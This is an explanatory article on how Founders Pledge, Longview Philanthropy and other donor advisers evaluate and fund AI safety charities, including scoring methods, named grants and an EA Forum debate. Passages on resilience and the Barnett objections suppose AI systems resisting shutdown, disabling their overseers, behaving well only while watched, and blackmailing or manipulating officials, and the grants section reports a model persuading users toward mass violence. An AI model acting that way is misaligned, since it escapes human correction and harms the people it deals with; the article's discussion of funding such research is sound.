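# AI safety funding recommendations by Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and other donor advisers

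## What donor advisers do, and their first AI recommendations

A donor adviser is an organisation that researches charities and recommends some of them to donors, who are usually wealthy. A handful recommend groups working on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, or on AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. The most prominent are Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs, and Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises very rich individuals. Both treat AI as a global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, alongside others such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

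The advice is mostly free. Founders Pledge is funded by gifts from its members and other donors, and Longview does not charge the major donors it advises. In *Our approach to charity*, Founders Pledge staff estimate that the work for a report takes two to six months, with about 20 days spent on each charity they recommend. They start with a pressing problem, choose the most promising solutions, and then look for charities that carry those solutions out. They assess each charity's track record, team, future plans, cost-effectiveness and ability to make good use of more money. This approach saves them from reviewing every charity in a field, but they acknowledge that they sometimes miss excellent ones.

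Founders Pledge justifies the effort by pointing to how much charities differ in the good they do. By its account, a donor with $1 million who follows the research can do as much good as an ordinary donor with $100 million. The evidence comes from fields where researchers can run tests. Among education programmes that raised test scores at all, the best did about 1,000 times as much per dollar as the worst, though Founders Pledge adds that noisy data exaggerate the gap. AI safety has no equivalent of test scores, so for research and policy work the organisation turns to "hits-based giving", which it likens to venture capital. Donors back risky projects and expect a few very large successes to make up for many failures. Such recommendations rest much more on judgement of people and plans than on measured results.

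Advisers deliver their conclusions in three ways. A published recommendation names a charity and gives the reasons publicly, so anyone can dispute them, and donors decide whether to give. A private recommendation goes only to selected donors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Longview Philanthropy offers private AI recommendations to people giving more than $100,000. It looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, that can accept money only from certain donors (such as those in a particular country), or that would benefit from a wider mix of backers. A pooled fund collects money from many donors, and its managers choose the grants, so donors are in effect choosing the managers. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund takes money from anyone, and so does the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, described in Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* listing.

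### Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy

David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge in London in 2015. Members promise to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their companies. By the end of 2020 they had pledged about $3.5 billion, according to the *Trustees' Report* (2020) of Founders for Good, the British charity behind the organisation. By 2024 the pledges had passed $10 billion, and Founders Pledge said members had donated more than $950 million.

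Roughly a tenth of the pledged money had reached charity. Some gap is expected, since founders who have not sold their companies have no proceeds to share. The total also covers every cause members choose to support, and Founders Pledge researches climate change, global health and education as well as AI. When a member wants to give, staff on the Deployment Team check the recipient and recommend the grant, and the trustees or their delegates approve it.

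Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, is younger than Founders Pledge and has fewer, richer clients. It mainly educates and advises people who could sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise by some of the world's wealthiest people to donate most of their fortunes. It concentrates on advanced AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, a much narrower range than Founders Pledge covers. In 2025 it directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects, and it entered 2026 with six staff making AI grants and four making nuclear grants.

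### The 2019 report on existential risk

Founders Pledge first made the case for AI charities at length in *Safeguarding the future*, a report by John Halstead (2019) on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of irreversible damage to civilisation. Halstead argued that humanity has existed for 200,000 years and could last for millions more, so members who value future generations should make protecting civilisation a top priority. Most of the eleven commenters on the report came from organisations already concerned with such risks.

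Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary* puts the risk of a global catastrophe this century at "plausibly greater than 1 in 100". This figure covers all causes together, and the report gives no separate figure for AI. The estimate is based on expert surveys and the staff's own reading of the evidence. A footnote attributes an estimate of about 1 in 12 to the philosopher Toby Ord, although his book *The Precipice* puts existential risk over the century at 1 in 6. The report places biotechnology and advanced AI at the top of its list of threats, ahead of nuclear war and climate change. It gives little weight to natural disasters, and Founders Pledge elsewhere puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening asteroid or comet this century at around 1 in a million.

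A large risk is not necessarily a good cause for a donor, because others may already be dealing with it. Founders Pledge argued that the field was neglected. Future people gain most from a safer world, but they cannot vote or pay for it. Each country gets only part of the benefit, and politicians give little attention to dangers that have never materialised. A new donor could therefore hope to find good projects that nobody had funded.

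Founders Pledge's *The case for longtermism and safeguarding the future* sets out the philosophical argument. Longtermism is roughly the view that an action's effects on the very distant future largely determine how much good it does. The argument has three premises: future people matter, there could be an enormous number of them (up to 10^32, by one estimate), and people alive today can affect their lives. It depends most on the third, which is also the hardest to defend. Founders Pledge admits that changing the distant future "seems extremely difficult", since most effects fade or get reversed. It answers that preventing extinction is an exception, because it determines whether those people exist at all. A donor can reject this argument and still care about a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe within a lifetime, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund now appeals to both motives.

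Founders Pledge recommended five places to give:

- the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University
- the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University
- the biosecurity programmes of the Nuclear Threat Initiative
- Philip Tetlock's research at the University of Pennsylvania on forecasting global catastrophic risks

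The first two bore directly on AI. The five names most likely date from a December 2020 update to the report. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the original report to January 2019 and puts the number of recommended organisations at four. Founders Pledge evaluated Tetlock's work in November 2020, according to its *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*. CHAI was part of the original round, since CHAI (2019) announced its own recommendation on 12 June of that year.

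### Why CHAI and CSET

Halstead's report suggested three ways donors could reduce the risk from AI. They could help build a field of researchers who take safety seriously, which would bring benefits over decades. They could fund technical research, which might matter more if advanced AI arrived sooner than expected. Or they could support work on governance, then in its early stages. CHAI covered the first two and some of the third. Funding CSET would support governance work, though its success was uncertain.

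The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, helps lead CHAI, which began work in 2016. In the standard design, engineers give a machine a fixed objective. CHAI's researchers instead want machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, are uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. In their best-known technique, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to work it out from what the person does. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* credits CHAI with a proof that this produces machines "necessarily deferential to humans". That claim is too strong, because such a machine has a reason to defer only while it is unsure what the person wants and can take the person's behaviour as a good guide.

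Founders Pledge's case for CHAI also rested on the researchers it trained and its reputation. CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21 and taking about seven interns a year, and former members had gone on to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Its 2019 workshop drew 85 people and cost about $1,000 per person. Russell's book *Human Compatible* and a short film against autonomous weapons, which had more than 70 million views, had brought concerns about AI to a wide audience. Founders Pledge thought a respected university centre was especially valuable while many researchers still regarded AI risk as a fringe concern.

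This evidence shows that CHAI was busy and well regarded, but not how much safer it made AI or what another $100,000 would buy. The profile includes no costs other than the workshop bill, and no estimate of how much more money CHAI could use. To judge whether CHAI was helping the field grow, Founders Pledge deferred to one expert, Daniel Dewey, and cited a 2017 list of suggestions by staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety charities for most of this period. CHAI was about a year old when that list appeared.

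Founders Pledge relied heavily on Open Philanthropy for these recommendations. It thanked Open Philanthropy's current and former staff for their expertise and background research, and its first stated reason for choosing both CHAI and CSET was that Open Philanthropy recommended them. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made it several unrelated grants. Borrowing research in this way can be sensible, because it frees Founders Pledge's own staff to work on questions that nobody else has covered. Founders Pledge does the same in global health, where it relies on the charity evaluator GiveWell. Donors should still not count the endorsements from Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy as independent.

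The problem is sharper with CSET, because Open Philanthropy had paid for its creation. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the think tank, which aimed to inform American policy on security and new technology and to train people for later work in government. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, by the researcher Aidan Goth, recommends CSET mainly for the strength of the organisation, and above all for its founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency.

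Goth acknowledged that there was little other evidence. CSET supplied two case studies of its influence, but Founders Pledge could publish only one. CSET researchers had joined workshops at the US Department of Defense while officials there drafted principles for the military use of AI, and the supporting documents list two CSET members as consultants. Goth took this as "some evidence" of CSET's reputation and influence. Founders Pledge had found no thorough study of whether the principles did any good or how much CSET had shaped them.

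Goth also left open how much of CSET's funding gap other donors would fill. That matters for a gift's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a private donation leads a larger funder to give less, the charity gains less than the amount donated. People in this field call this funging. Open Philanthropy later added more than $50 million to its original grant, bringing CSET's funding above $100 million over five years, according to the EA Forum entry. CSET announced the new agreement in August 2021.

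A month earlier Founders Pledge had reported on an attempt to let entrepreneurs choose for themselves. Erik Bergman, a member who co-founded the marketing company Catena Media, put up $100,000, and guests at a technology gathering in London heard about four of the recommended options and voted. Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the Future of Humanity* lists the results as $43,280 for CHAI, $22,390 for Tetlock's research, $17,910 for CSET and $16,420 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. CHAI and CSET, the two AI organisations, received about 61 per cent between them. CSET's share was very little compared with what Open Philanthropy was about to provide, and it was probably worth more as publicity for the cause, which Bergman said was part of the aim.

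### Other advisers, and the new AI money

Giving What We Can and the Effective Institutions Project do similar work. Giving What We Can, best known for asking people to pledge a tenth of their income, lists funds that the public can donate to and runs its own pooled fund, the Risks and Resilience Fund. It also helped Longview set up the Emerging Challenges Fund. The Effective Institutions Project is closer to an adviser for large donors. Its senior AI programme officer, Tyler John, wrote *The Foundation Layer*, a guide to philanthropy for the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

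John also manages a fund based on the guide. As Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* sets out, the money goes to five areas:

- alignment science, to make AI reliably follow instructions
- technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to verify that states comply with treaties
- defences against pandemics that AI might help someone cause
- work against the concentration of power, including audits of AI models and human oversight of advanced AI
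- talent and infrastructure for all of the above

Treaty verification and model audits are much more specific than the general call for governance research in Halstead's report.

Advisers may soon have far more money to compete for. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. They held about $99 billion in stock at the latest private share price, according to Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Anthropic has also pledged 5 per cent of its shares, and charities were preparing to expand because of its stock market listing, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Spread evenly over twenty years, the founders' pledge alone would be almost $4 billion a year, about eighty times what Longview directed in 2025. Nobody yet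 knows how much of it will go to AI safety.

The money may also never arrive. Anthropic's securities filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. Wired raised the same doubt about AI fortunes in general in August 2026, noting that such promises are voluntary and open-ended, in an article summarised in AInauten News' *These AI Barons Are Ready to Give Away Their Fortunes* (2026). Even money that donors have formally given away can take years to reach charities. Many newly rich founders will put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose charities later, with no deadline. Allardice and Goldberg write in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (2026) that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out around a quarter of it a year, some of it to other donor-advised funds. They want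 providers that actively move money to charities, and independent evaluators to recommend where it should go. Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which offers roughly what they propose.

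## How Founders Pledge scores AI charities

Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* explains that staff choose problems to work on by how large they are, how little money they attract and whether anyone has a plausible way to solve them. Staff then recommend only the charities that pass a benchmark for impact. In global health, the benchmark can be lives saved per dollar, based on randomised trials. AI safety has no such trials, and if a catastrophe never comes, it will be hard to tell which charities helped to prevent it.

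The high stakes also make it easy to argue for a charity one already likes, according to Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*. Some donors value the future so highly that even a minute chance of protecting it would justify almost any grant. Staff still wanted numbers because words are too vague. People take "a real possibility" to mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance.

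### Petrov points

The organisation's earlier system scored charities in Petrov points, named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. A charity earned one point if $1 million would raise the value of the whole future by one part in ten billion. The charity could do this by lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, or by making the future better if none occurs.

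If the whole gain came from a lower risk of extinction this century, one Petrov point would mean about 0.8 lives saved per $1 million, on average, among the eight billion people now alive. A charity needed a great many points to look good beside the best health charities, unless the donor cared about future people. Rethink Priorities, a research group, similarly measures hundredths of a percentage point of risk removed per billion dollars. One of those units equals about 1,000 Petrov points on the same assumption.

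Estimating the points took too much work. A large group of staff had to meet, discuss a charity at length and agree on a figure, then meet again whenever they wanted to update it. Founders Pledge also admitted that the estimates had no real grounding in data and that outsiders found the unit hard to understand. But the Petrov system, however shaky, did estimate how much good a charity did. Its replacement only compares charities with each other, so one would still rank first even if none of them reduced the risk from AI at all.

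### Impact multipliers

A researcher can sometimes judge which of two charities is better without knowing how good either is. If both lobby governments, the researcher may not know whether lobbying makes a donation twice or twenty times as effective, but that uncertainty applies to both and mostly cancels out in the comparison. Founders Pledge's climate team made this argument for its own grants, and the staff who assess AI charities use much the same reasoning.

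To compare charities that do different things, staff look for impact multipliers, features that tend to make one funding opportunity more effective than another in the same field. The climate team gives an example from global health. It estimates that helping the world's poorest people does about 100 times as much good as helping poor people in a rich country, and that choosing a very good charity for the world's poorest increases the impact about another tenfold. Knowing what kind of work a charity does can therefore matter more than knowing its accounts in detail. A charity with several multipliers should do better still, because their effects multiply. Three features that each tripled a charity's impact would together increase it 27-fold.

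Founders Pledge illustrates this with two invented biosecurity charities. BioPSA studies catastrophic biological risks and briefs the American government on them, while VaccDev develops vaccines against particular dangerous pathogens. Both address extreme threats, but BioPSA's work covers a wider range of them, and it tries to influence how the government spends money instead of relying only on its own staff. Researchers would therefore judge BioPSA the better choice, other things being equal. This example is easy because VaccDev is not ahead on any feature. If each charity led on one, researchers would have to decide which feature mattered more, and Founders Pledge gives no weights for that.

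AI charities are harder to score than climate charities. The climate team places climate in the middle of a range that runs from health programmes with trial evidence to AI, where people are often unsure whether an action helps or harms. Multipliers are much less useful when nobody knows the direction of the effect. A charity that persuades a government to adopt a bad AI policy also uses public resources on a large scale, so the multiplier increases the damage.

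### The Elo calculation

Founders Pledge first tried to give each multiplier a number and calculate ratings directly, but staff found the results too uncertain to rely on. In 2023 Tom Barnes, one of its researchers, suggested borrowing the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Each charity starts with a rating of 1000. Researchers compare it with another charity, choose a winner or declare a tie, and must be able to support the decision with evidence. The winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating.

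The standard chess formula begins with the result that the ratings predict. If A and B are the two charities' ratings, the first charity's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two equal charities each have an expected score of 0.5. After the comparison, the first charity's rating changes by

32 × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The number 32 sets the most that one comparison can change a rating. Founders Pledge then converts the rating R into a final score:

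100 × 10^((R − 1000)/200)

A rating of 1000 becomes a score of 100, and each additional 200 rating points multiplies the score by ten, so a charity rated 1400 scores 10,000.

In Founders Pledge's example, BioPSA is new and scores 100, while VaccDev scores 603, which corresponds to a rating of 1156. BioPSA's expected score is 0.29, so its win is a mild upset and earns it 32 × 0.71, or about 23 rating points. Its final score rises to 130 and VaccDev's falls to 462. BioPSA then meets three more invented charities:

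| Opponent | Winner | BioPSA's new score | Opponent's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaccDev | BioPSA | 130 | 462 |
| NewBio | NewBio | 110 | 204 |
| RiskGo | BioPSA | 130 | 72 |
| AITeam | BioPSA | 160 | 155 |

VaccDev still ends with almost three times BioPSA's score, even though researchers have just judged BioPSA better. That is reasonable if VaccDev earned its rating in many earlier comparisons and the latest verdict might be wrong. But a new charity's score also depends heavily on its starting score, because one comparison can raise a score of 100 to at most 145 or lower it to no lower than 69, however good or bad the charity is. Founders Pledge considers it an advantage that a charity needs only one comparison to get a rating, though it acknowledges that an accurate rating takes several.

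Researchers record which charity wins each comparison but not by how much, so the final scores don't measure how much good charities do. Founders Pledge chose to treat every 200 points as a tenfold difference, to convey how widely it believes charities differ. Under the chess formula, a charity 200 points ahead has an expected score of only 76 per cent, roughly three wins in four. If Founders Pledge had assigned the factor of ten to 400 points instead, the same 200-point lead would have represented about a threefold difference.

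Repeated comparisons can also exaggerate the difference between charities. Researchers who compare the same two charities again using the same multipliers will probably reach the same verdict, so the repeat adds little evidence, unlike a new chess game, which either player could win. Yet each win moves the ratings further apart. If two charities start level and one wins every time, its score is more than ten times the other's after nine comparisons, even if researchers believe it is only slightly better.

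Founders Pledge is considering whether to record verdicts as probabilities, such as 90 per cent confidence that one charity is better. The gap between two charities' ratings would then stop growing once the expected score matched the researchers' confidence. But with the present conversion, 90 per cent confidence would lead to an 81-fold difference in score, even though researchers can be fairly sure that one charity is better without believing that it is 81 times better.

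Staff can update the scoring system quickly, use it for both small grants and long investigations, and combine the judgements of several researchers. They also have to say why they prefer one charity to another, which is easy to avoid when assessing charities one at a time. The ranking is more trustworthy than the gaps between scores, and it may be enough for choosing where to give.

A method from the climate team would keep more of the uncertainty. It runs thousands of simulations, each with different values for the multipliers. In a simple example, advocacy is equally likely to multiply a grant's impact by 10 or to halve it. Advocacy charities come out ahead on average, but the simulations also show that the most useful research would be finding out whether advocacy works. Combining Elo ratings with such simulations is one of Founders Pledge's open questions, along with how many comparisons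 to require and whether recent ones should count for more.

Outsiders cannot check how the system works on real charities. Founders Pledge keeps its ratings private because they contain confidential information, though it offers to help other evaluators build their own. A charity may well speak more freely about its plans and weaknesses if its answers stay private. But publishing the score needed for a recommendation, along with a few verdicts and the reasons behind them, would let donors judge the method without exposing most of the confidential information.

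### The 2024 report on advanced AI

Barnes also wrote Founders Pledge's main report on AI, released in June 2024 in a condensed version and a 140-page technical one. He had spent part of that year on secondment to the British government as an AI policy expert. He left convinced that governments were unprepared for the dangers ahead, according to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*.

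*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) summarised the argument that donors had to step in. Highly capable general AI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and possibly within a few years, bringing risks up to and including catastrophe. Companies were racing to build it without enough caution. Governments lacked the resources and expertise to restrain them, and the companies might come to dominate their own regulators. Barnes recommended that donors prioritise making the world more resilient to AI failures, improving governments' capacity to deal with AI, coordinating the major players, and advancing technical safety research.

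Resilience was the most unusual of these. Most donors concerned about AI pay for work to stop companies from releasing dangerous systems. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* compares this to fire safety, where a building needs alarms and an evacuation plan as well as rules to prevent fires. Resilience work is meant to raise the "takeover threshold", the level of ability an AI system would need to disempower humanity. Examples include:

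- ways to shut down a dangerous system quickly
- training for officials who might face blackmail or manipulation by an AI
- bans on advanced AI in the control of nuclear weapons
- guarantees of some resources for a misaligned AI, so that it has less reason to seize everything

Founders Pledge favours resilience work because it still helps if prevention fails, covers many threats at once and attracts few other donors. The first two reasons closely resemble the biosecurity multipliers for extreme threats and for work that does not depend on a particular threat. Founders Pledge also expects resilience to be easier than prevention, since planners can build on existing methods for handling crises. That seems right for contingency plans but is much less clear for shutdown mechanisms, which would have to work against a system that could resist them.

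Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* now treats cooperation between great powers as a precondition for handling powerful technology safely. Its AI work covers ways to test and control AI systems, exercises that prepare policymakers for advanced AI, and advocacy that can survive a change of government.

### The four recommended charities

Founders Pledge named one charity for each of the report's priorities. It did not name CHAI or CSET, the AI charities it had recommended in the earlier report.

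For resilience, Founders Pledge chose the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises officials on AI, biological threats and managing extreme risks. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists several policies that the centre helped to shape. The Ministry of Defence named AI as a potential extreme risk in its AI strategy, the government drew on the centre's expertise for its 2023 biosecurity strategy, and officials extended the horizon of the national risk assessment from two years to five. This is the most detailed record of influence in the four profiles, although only the defence strategy concerns AI directly. Founders Pledge does not estimate how much would have changed without the centre. Its assessment seems to predate the 2024 report, since it describes Britain's autumn 2023 AI safety summit as a future event. The centre then had nine staff and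 hoped to have fifteen by 2025.

Founders Pledge chose the Institute for Law and AI for government capacity. The institute researches how to regulate AI and helps lawmakers draft clear rules that can survive a challenge in court. The argument for funding it is that few people understand both AI and legislation, and a badly drafted law may fail however good its aims. The evidence is weaker than the argument, since Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* credits the institute with "valuable guidance" to policymakers and with training lawyers who went on to influential posts, but gives no example of a law it improved. With more money, the institute planned to hire operations and research staff, advise more policymakers and expand its training.

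Founders Pledge picked the Effective Institutions Project for coordination. The project is itself a donor adviser and is now the home of *The Foundation Layer*. It also tries to bring together rival camps in the AI debate and connects AI companies with safety researchers. One of its workshops drew funders who planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy in 2024, according to a message from the project in Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*. Helping those funders spend even a small part of that money better could be worth far more than the workshop cost. But for a donation to have an effect, the project has to influence a funder, the funder has to influence a charity, and often the charity has to influence a government. Founders Pledge mostly describes the project's potential and gives no example of a grant that changed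 because of the project's advice.

FAR AI is the only one of the four that mainly does technical research. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* cites the charity's discovery of weaknesses in superhuman Go programs that let a person beat them. FAR AI also tested GPT-4 for flaws and organised talks between Western and Chinese scientists. The Go result is good evidence of skill, and it shows that a system can perform very well in general but fail badly against an opponent who knows its weakness. Founders Pledge also writes that FAR AI has influenced research at major AI companies, but doesn't name any project. It says FAR AI stands out because it works on an issue that could shape humanity's future. Every other AI safety charity works on that issue too, so this doesn't explain why Founders Pledge chose FAR AI over them.

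The other three charities try to influence governments or funders, as BioPSA does in the invented example. FAR AI looks more like VaccDev because it does much of its work in-house, though its workshops and talks could extend its reach. None of the four profiles includes an Elo score or a comparison with a named alternative. Larger funders have also supported some of these groups. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a £4 million grant to the centre, with up to £3 million more in matching funds. FAR AI has since announced more than $30 million from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

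### Objections to the report

Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the EA Forum, challenged several of the report's claims within days of its release. Barnes had argued that AI companies act irresponsibly because they keep the profits while everyone shares the harm, as when a chemical company pollutes a river. Barnett answered that an existential catastrophe would also kill a company's own people, so a well-informed company might have no reason to race. He thought the main danger was ignorance, because nobody can predict the long-term effects of using AI widely. A tax on AI development might help if the problem is harm to others, but research is the better remedy for ignorance.

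Barnett is right to separate the two problems, but companies still have a bad incentive even when they share the danger. A company that takes a risk with eight billion lives bears only a tiny part of the possible loss and may keep much of the gain. It may also expect a rival to take the risk anyway. Most of the report's recommendations hold whether companies are reckless or merely mistaken, since technical research and resilience would be useful in both cases.

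Barnett also disputed the report's claim that developers must align a powerful AI "on the first try". The report argued that people would shut down an AI they caught misbehaving, so a misaligned AI would try to disable them first. Barnett replied that the first general systems would be too weak to do this, so developers would learn from many attempts at aligning weaker systems before anyone built one that could overpower humanity. He added that if "first try" meant only that society could not reverse the spread of AI, the same was true of electricity and the internet.

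Developers have had many attempts with weaker systems, but the lessons may not carry over to a system that could succeed in taking control. An AI that behaves well only because people can still shut it down would pass the earlier tests and fail once people no longer could. Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that a single early mistake must be fatal, but it does not show that practice on weaker systems will be enough.

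Barnett's remaining objection was that an AI with its own goals need not steal, hack or manipulate. People with conflicting goals usually get what they want through trade and the law, and he argued that AI systems could do the same. That works only if the law can still restrain them. Barnett expected legal institutions to grow more capable as AI systems joined them, whereas Barnes's case for resilience assumes that existing defences may not be enough.

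Barnes did not answer these objections in the thread. He replied only to a reader who asked what "advanced AI" meant, saying that he used it much like "transformative AI" and had deliberately kept the definition loose. A tighter definition would have helped with the dispute over the "first try", which depends on how powerful a system must be to count as the first.

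## What the Founders Pledge and Longview funds paid for

Founders Pledge recommended four charities in 2024, but its pooled fund, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, gave none of them a grant in 2025. The fund's managers spent more than half of that year's money on unofficial diplomacy. Two of the four charities, FAR AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received grants in 2026, when the managers shifted funding towards testing AI models. Longview Philanthropy started a similar public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, in 2022 and closed it in 2026.

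The table lists grants from both funds that dealt wholly or partly with AI. The Founders Pledge figures come from the organization's *2025 Impact Report* and *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The others come from Longview Philanthropy's summary of its 2023 and 2024 grants.

| Fund and year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, 2025 | Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI among the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
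| | INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on AI and biotechnology |
| | Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Expertise on AI and biosecurity for the US government |
| | Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on superintelligence |
| | Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI |
| | Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control experts about AI |
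| | Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for US officials on US–China talks |
| Founders Pledge, 2026 | FAR AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people |
| | Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| | Apart Research | $200,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people |
| | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work in Britain |
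| | EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of test results |
| Longview, 2023 | METR (then ARC Evals) | $220,000 | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| | Harvard University | $110,000 | Research on how models work inside |
| | FAR AI | $100,000 | Research on weaknesses in superhuman AI |
| Longview, 2024 | Six European civil society groups | $733,000 | Work on the EU AI Act |
| | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Technical experts for government posts |
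| | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on AI and biosecurity policy |

The 2026 sums for FAR AI and Apart Research each include $100,000 that the Founders Pledge community gave separately from the fund. Longview's partners or another of its funds also contributed to the Harvard and METR projects.

### Great-power cooperation first

When Founders Pledge launched its fund in 2022, it focused mainly on international stability because it believed that relations between states shape several of the biggest risks. For example, a government that expects a rival to build superhuman AI first has a strong reason to hurry and neglect safety, and little reason to accept limits unless it can trust the rival to keep to them.

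Much of the money therefore went to Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states. Former officials can discuss ideas that serving diplomats cannot, and they may still know whom to call in a crisis. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to such backchannel programmes involving the United States. The fund's six diplomacy grants in 2025 totalled about $930,000, equal to almost a quarter of the upper estimate.

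If nobody is running a project that the managers want to fund, they try to create it by finding a team, helping design the work and providing the first money. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* gives the example of the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a forum hosted by the US National Academy of Sciences. Policymakers had complained that they could not keep track of the many unofficial dialogues, some of which duplicated each other while other topics got no attention. In 2024 Founders Pledge helped design a twice-yearly meeting to coordinate them and arranged a grant of $429,000. It also worked with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on a project about AI competition between the United States and China, for which the fund and a group of donors provided $300,000.

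This way of working strengthens the case that a grant made a difference, since the project would probably not exist without it. It also means the managers judge ideas they helped devise. The Conclave has since attracted other funders, which is some evidence that people outside Founders Pledge think it worthwhile.

The managers usually review grants every quarter. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, they generally do not take applications from charities but find projects through experts, partners and government contacts. They consider what would happen without the grant, how strong the organisation is, and whether the work could do harm or spread dangerous information. Founders Pledge pays the running costs from other gifts, so all the money donated to the fund goes to grants.

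The people making these decisions have changed. Christian Ruhl, who wrote much of Founders Pledge's research on nuclear risk, helped lead the fund until sometime in 2026. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, Libbie Prescott led the wider programme in 2025. Matt Lerner, the head of research, leads it now. Many donors who gave in 2025 were in effect trusting people who would not decide how most of the donors' money was spent.

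### The 2025 grants

In 2025 the fund granted $1,676,315 to ten projects. The seven in the table received about $990,000, or nearly 60 per cent. The rest went to work on nuclear risk, including $400,000 for research on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. As part of that project, the researchers are studying how AI agents might affect negotiations to end a war.

Three of the ten grants supported US–China dialogues on AI. One went to INHR, whose talks cover AI agents, artificial general intelligence and the use of AI in biology. Another paid the Institute for Security and Technology to plan a dialogue on superintelligence that would appeal to the Trump administration. The smallest helped the Brookings and Hoover Institutions share lessons from their existing talks with more officials.

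The Center for a New American Security's dialogue focuses on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make many of the chips and much of the equipment that advanced AI needs. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would probably require their help, but they had no regular forum for discussing those dangers with the United States. This is a more concrete theory of change than keeping channels open with China, because the three governments control supplies that AI developers cannot easily do without.

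Founders Pledge describes INHR's dialogues as among the most cost-effective ways to shape international discussion of extreme risks from AI and biotechnology, but offers no estimate to support this. For the dialogues to make AI safer, the experts have to agree on something useful, officials have to listen, and both governments have to act. An example of a policy that changed after an earlier dialogue would help, but the 2025 report mostly explains what the grants were for.

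The remaining AI grants went to journalism and arms control training. The grant to the Tarbell Center paid for about 14 news stories and one journalist's salary for a year. The Arms Control Negotiation Academy used its grant to add AI to its training because few arms control specialists had followed the technology closely. Their knowledge of how rival states have verified each other's promises could be useful if governments ever negotiate limits on AI.

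### From talks to tests

About two thirds of the money in the first AI grants of 2026 went to three groups that test AI models or make test results easier to use. Founders Pledge explained that governments were gaining powers they did not yet have the staff or methods to use. The EU AI Office was due to begin enforcing rules for the most capable models on 2 August 2026. In June President Trump had ordered American agencies to evaluate frontier models for hacking abilities before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already tested models, but companies took part voluntarily.

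A regulator that tests for the wrong dangers may approve a harmful model and lead others to believe it is safe. Founders Pledge started with manipulation because models often try to persuade people of harmful ideas when asked, and Google was the only major developer that formally tracked this ability in its safety framework. The EU AI Office was required to enforce standards on manipulation but needed outside groups to develop the tests.

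FAR AI had already shown that such work could change a company's behaviour. Its researchers found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly for the same thing. Google then built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is better evidence than a list of meetings with policymakers because it includes a fault, the company's response and a measured improvement.

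It is less clear that FAR AI needed this $500,000, because it has announced more than $30 million from other funders and might have done the work anyway. Founders Pledge argued that the testing groups needed money before the August deadline, but it dates the grants to FAR AI and Apart Research to June, and Apart's task force was meant to run for six months. The money may well have improved later enforcement, but it had little time to affect how the AI Office began.

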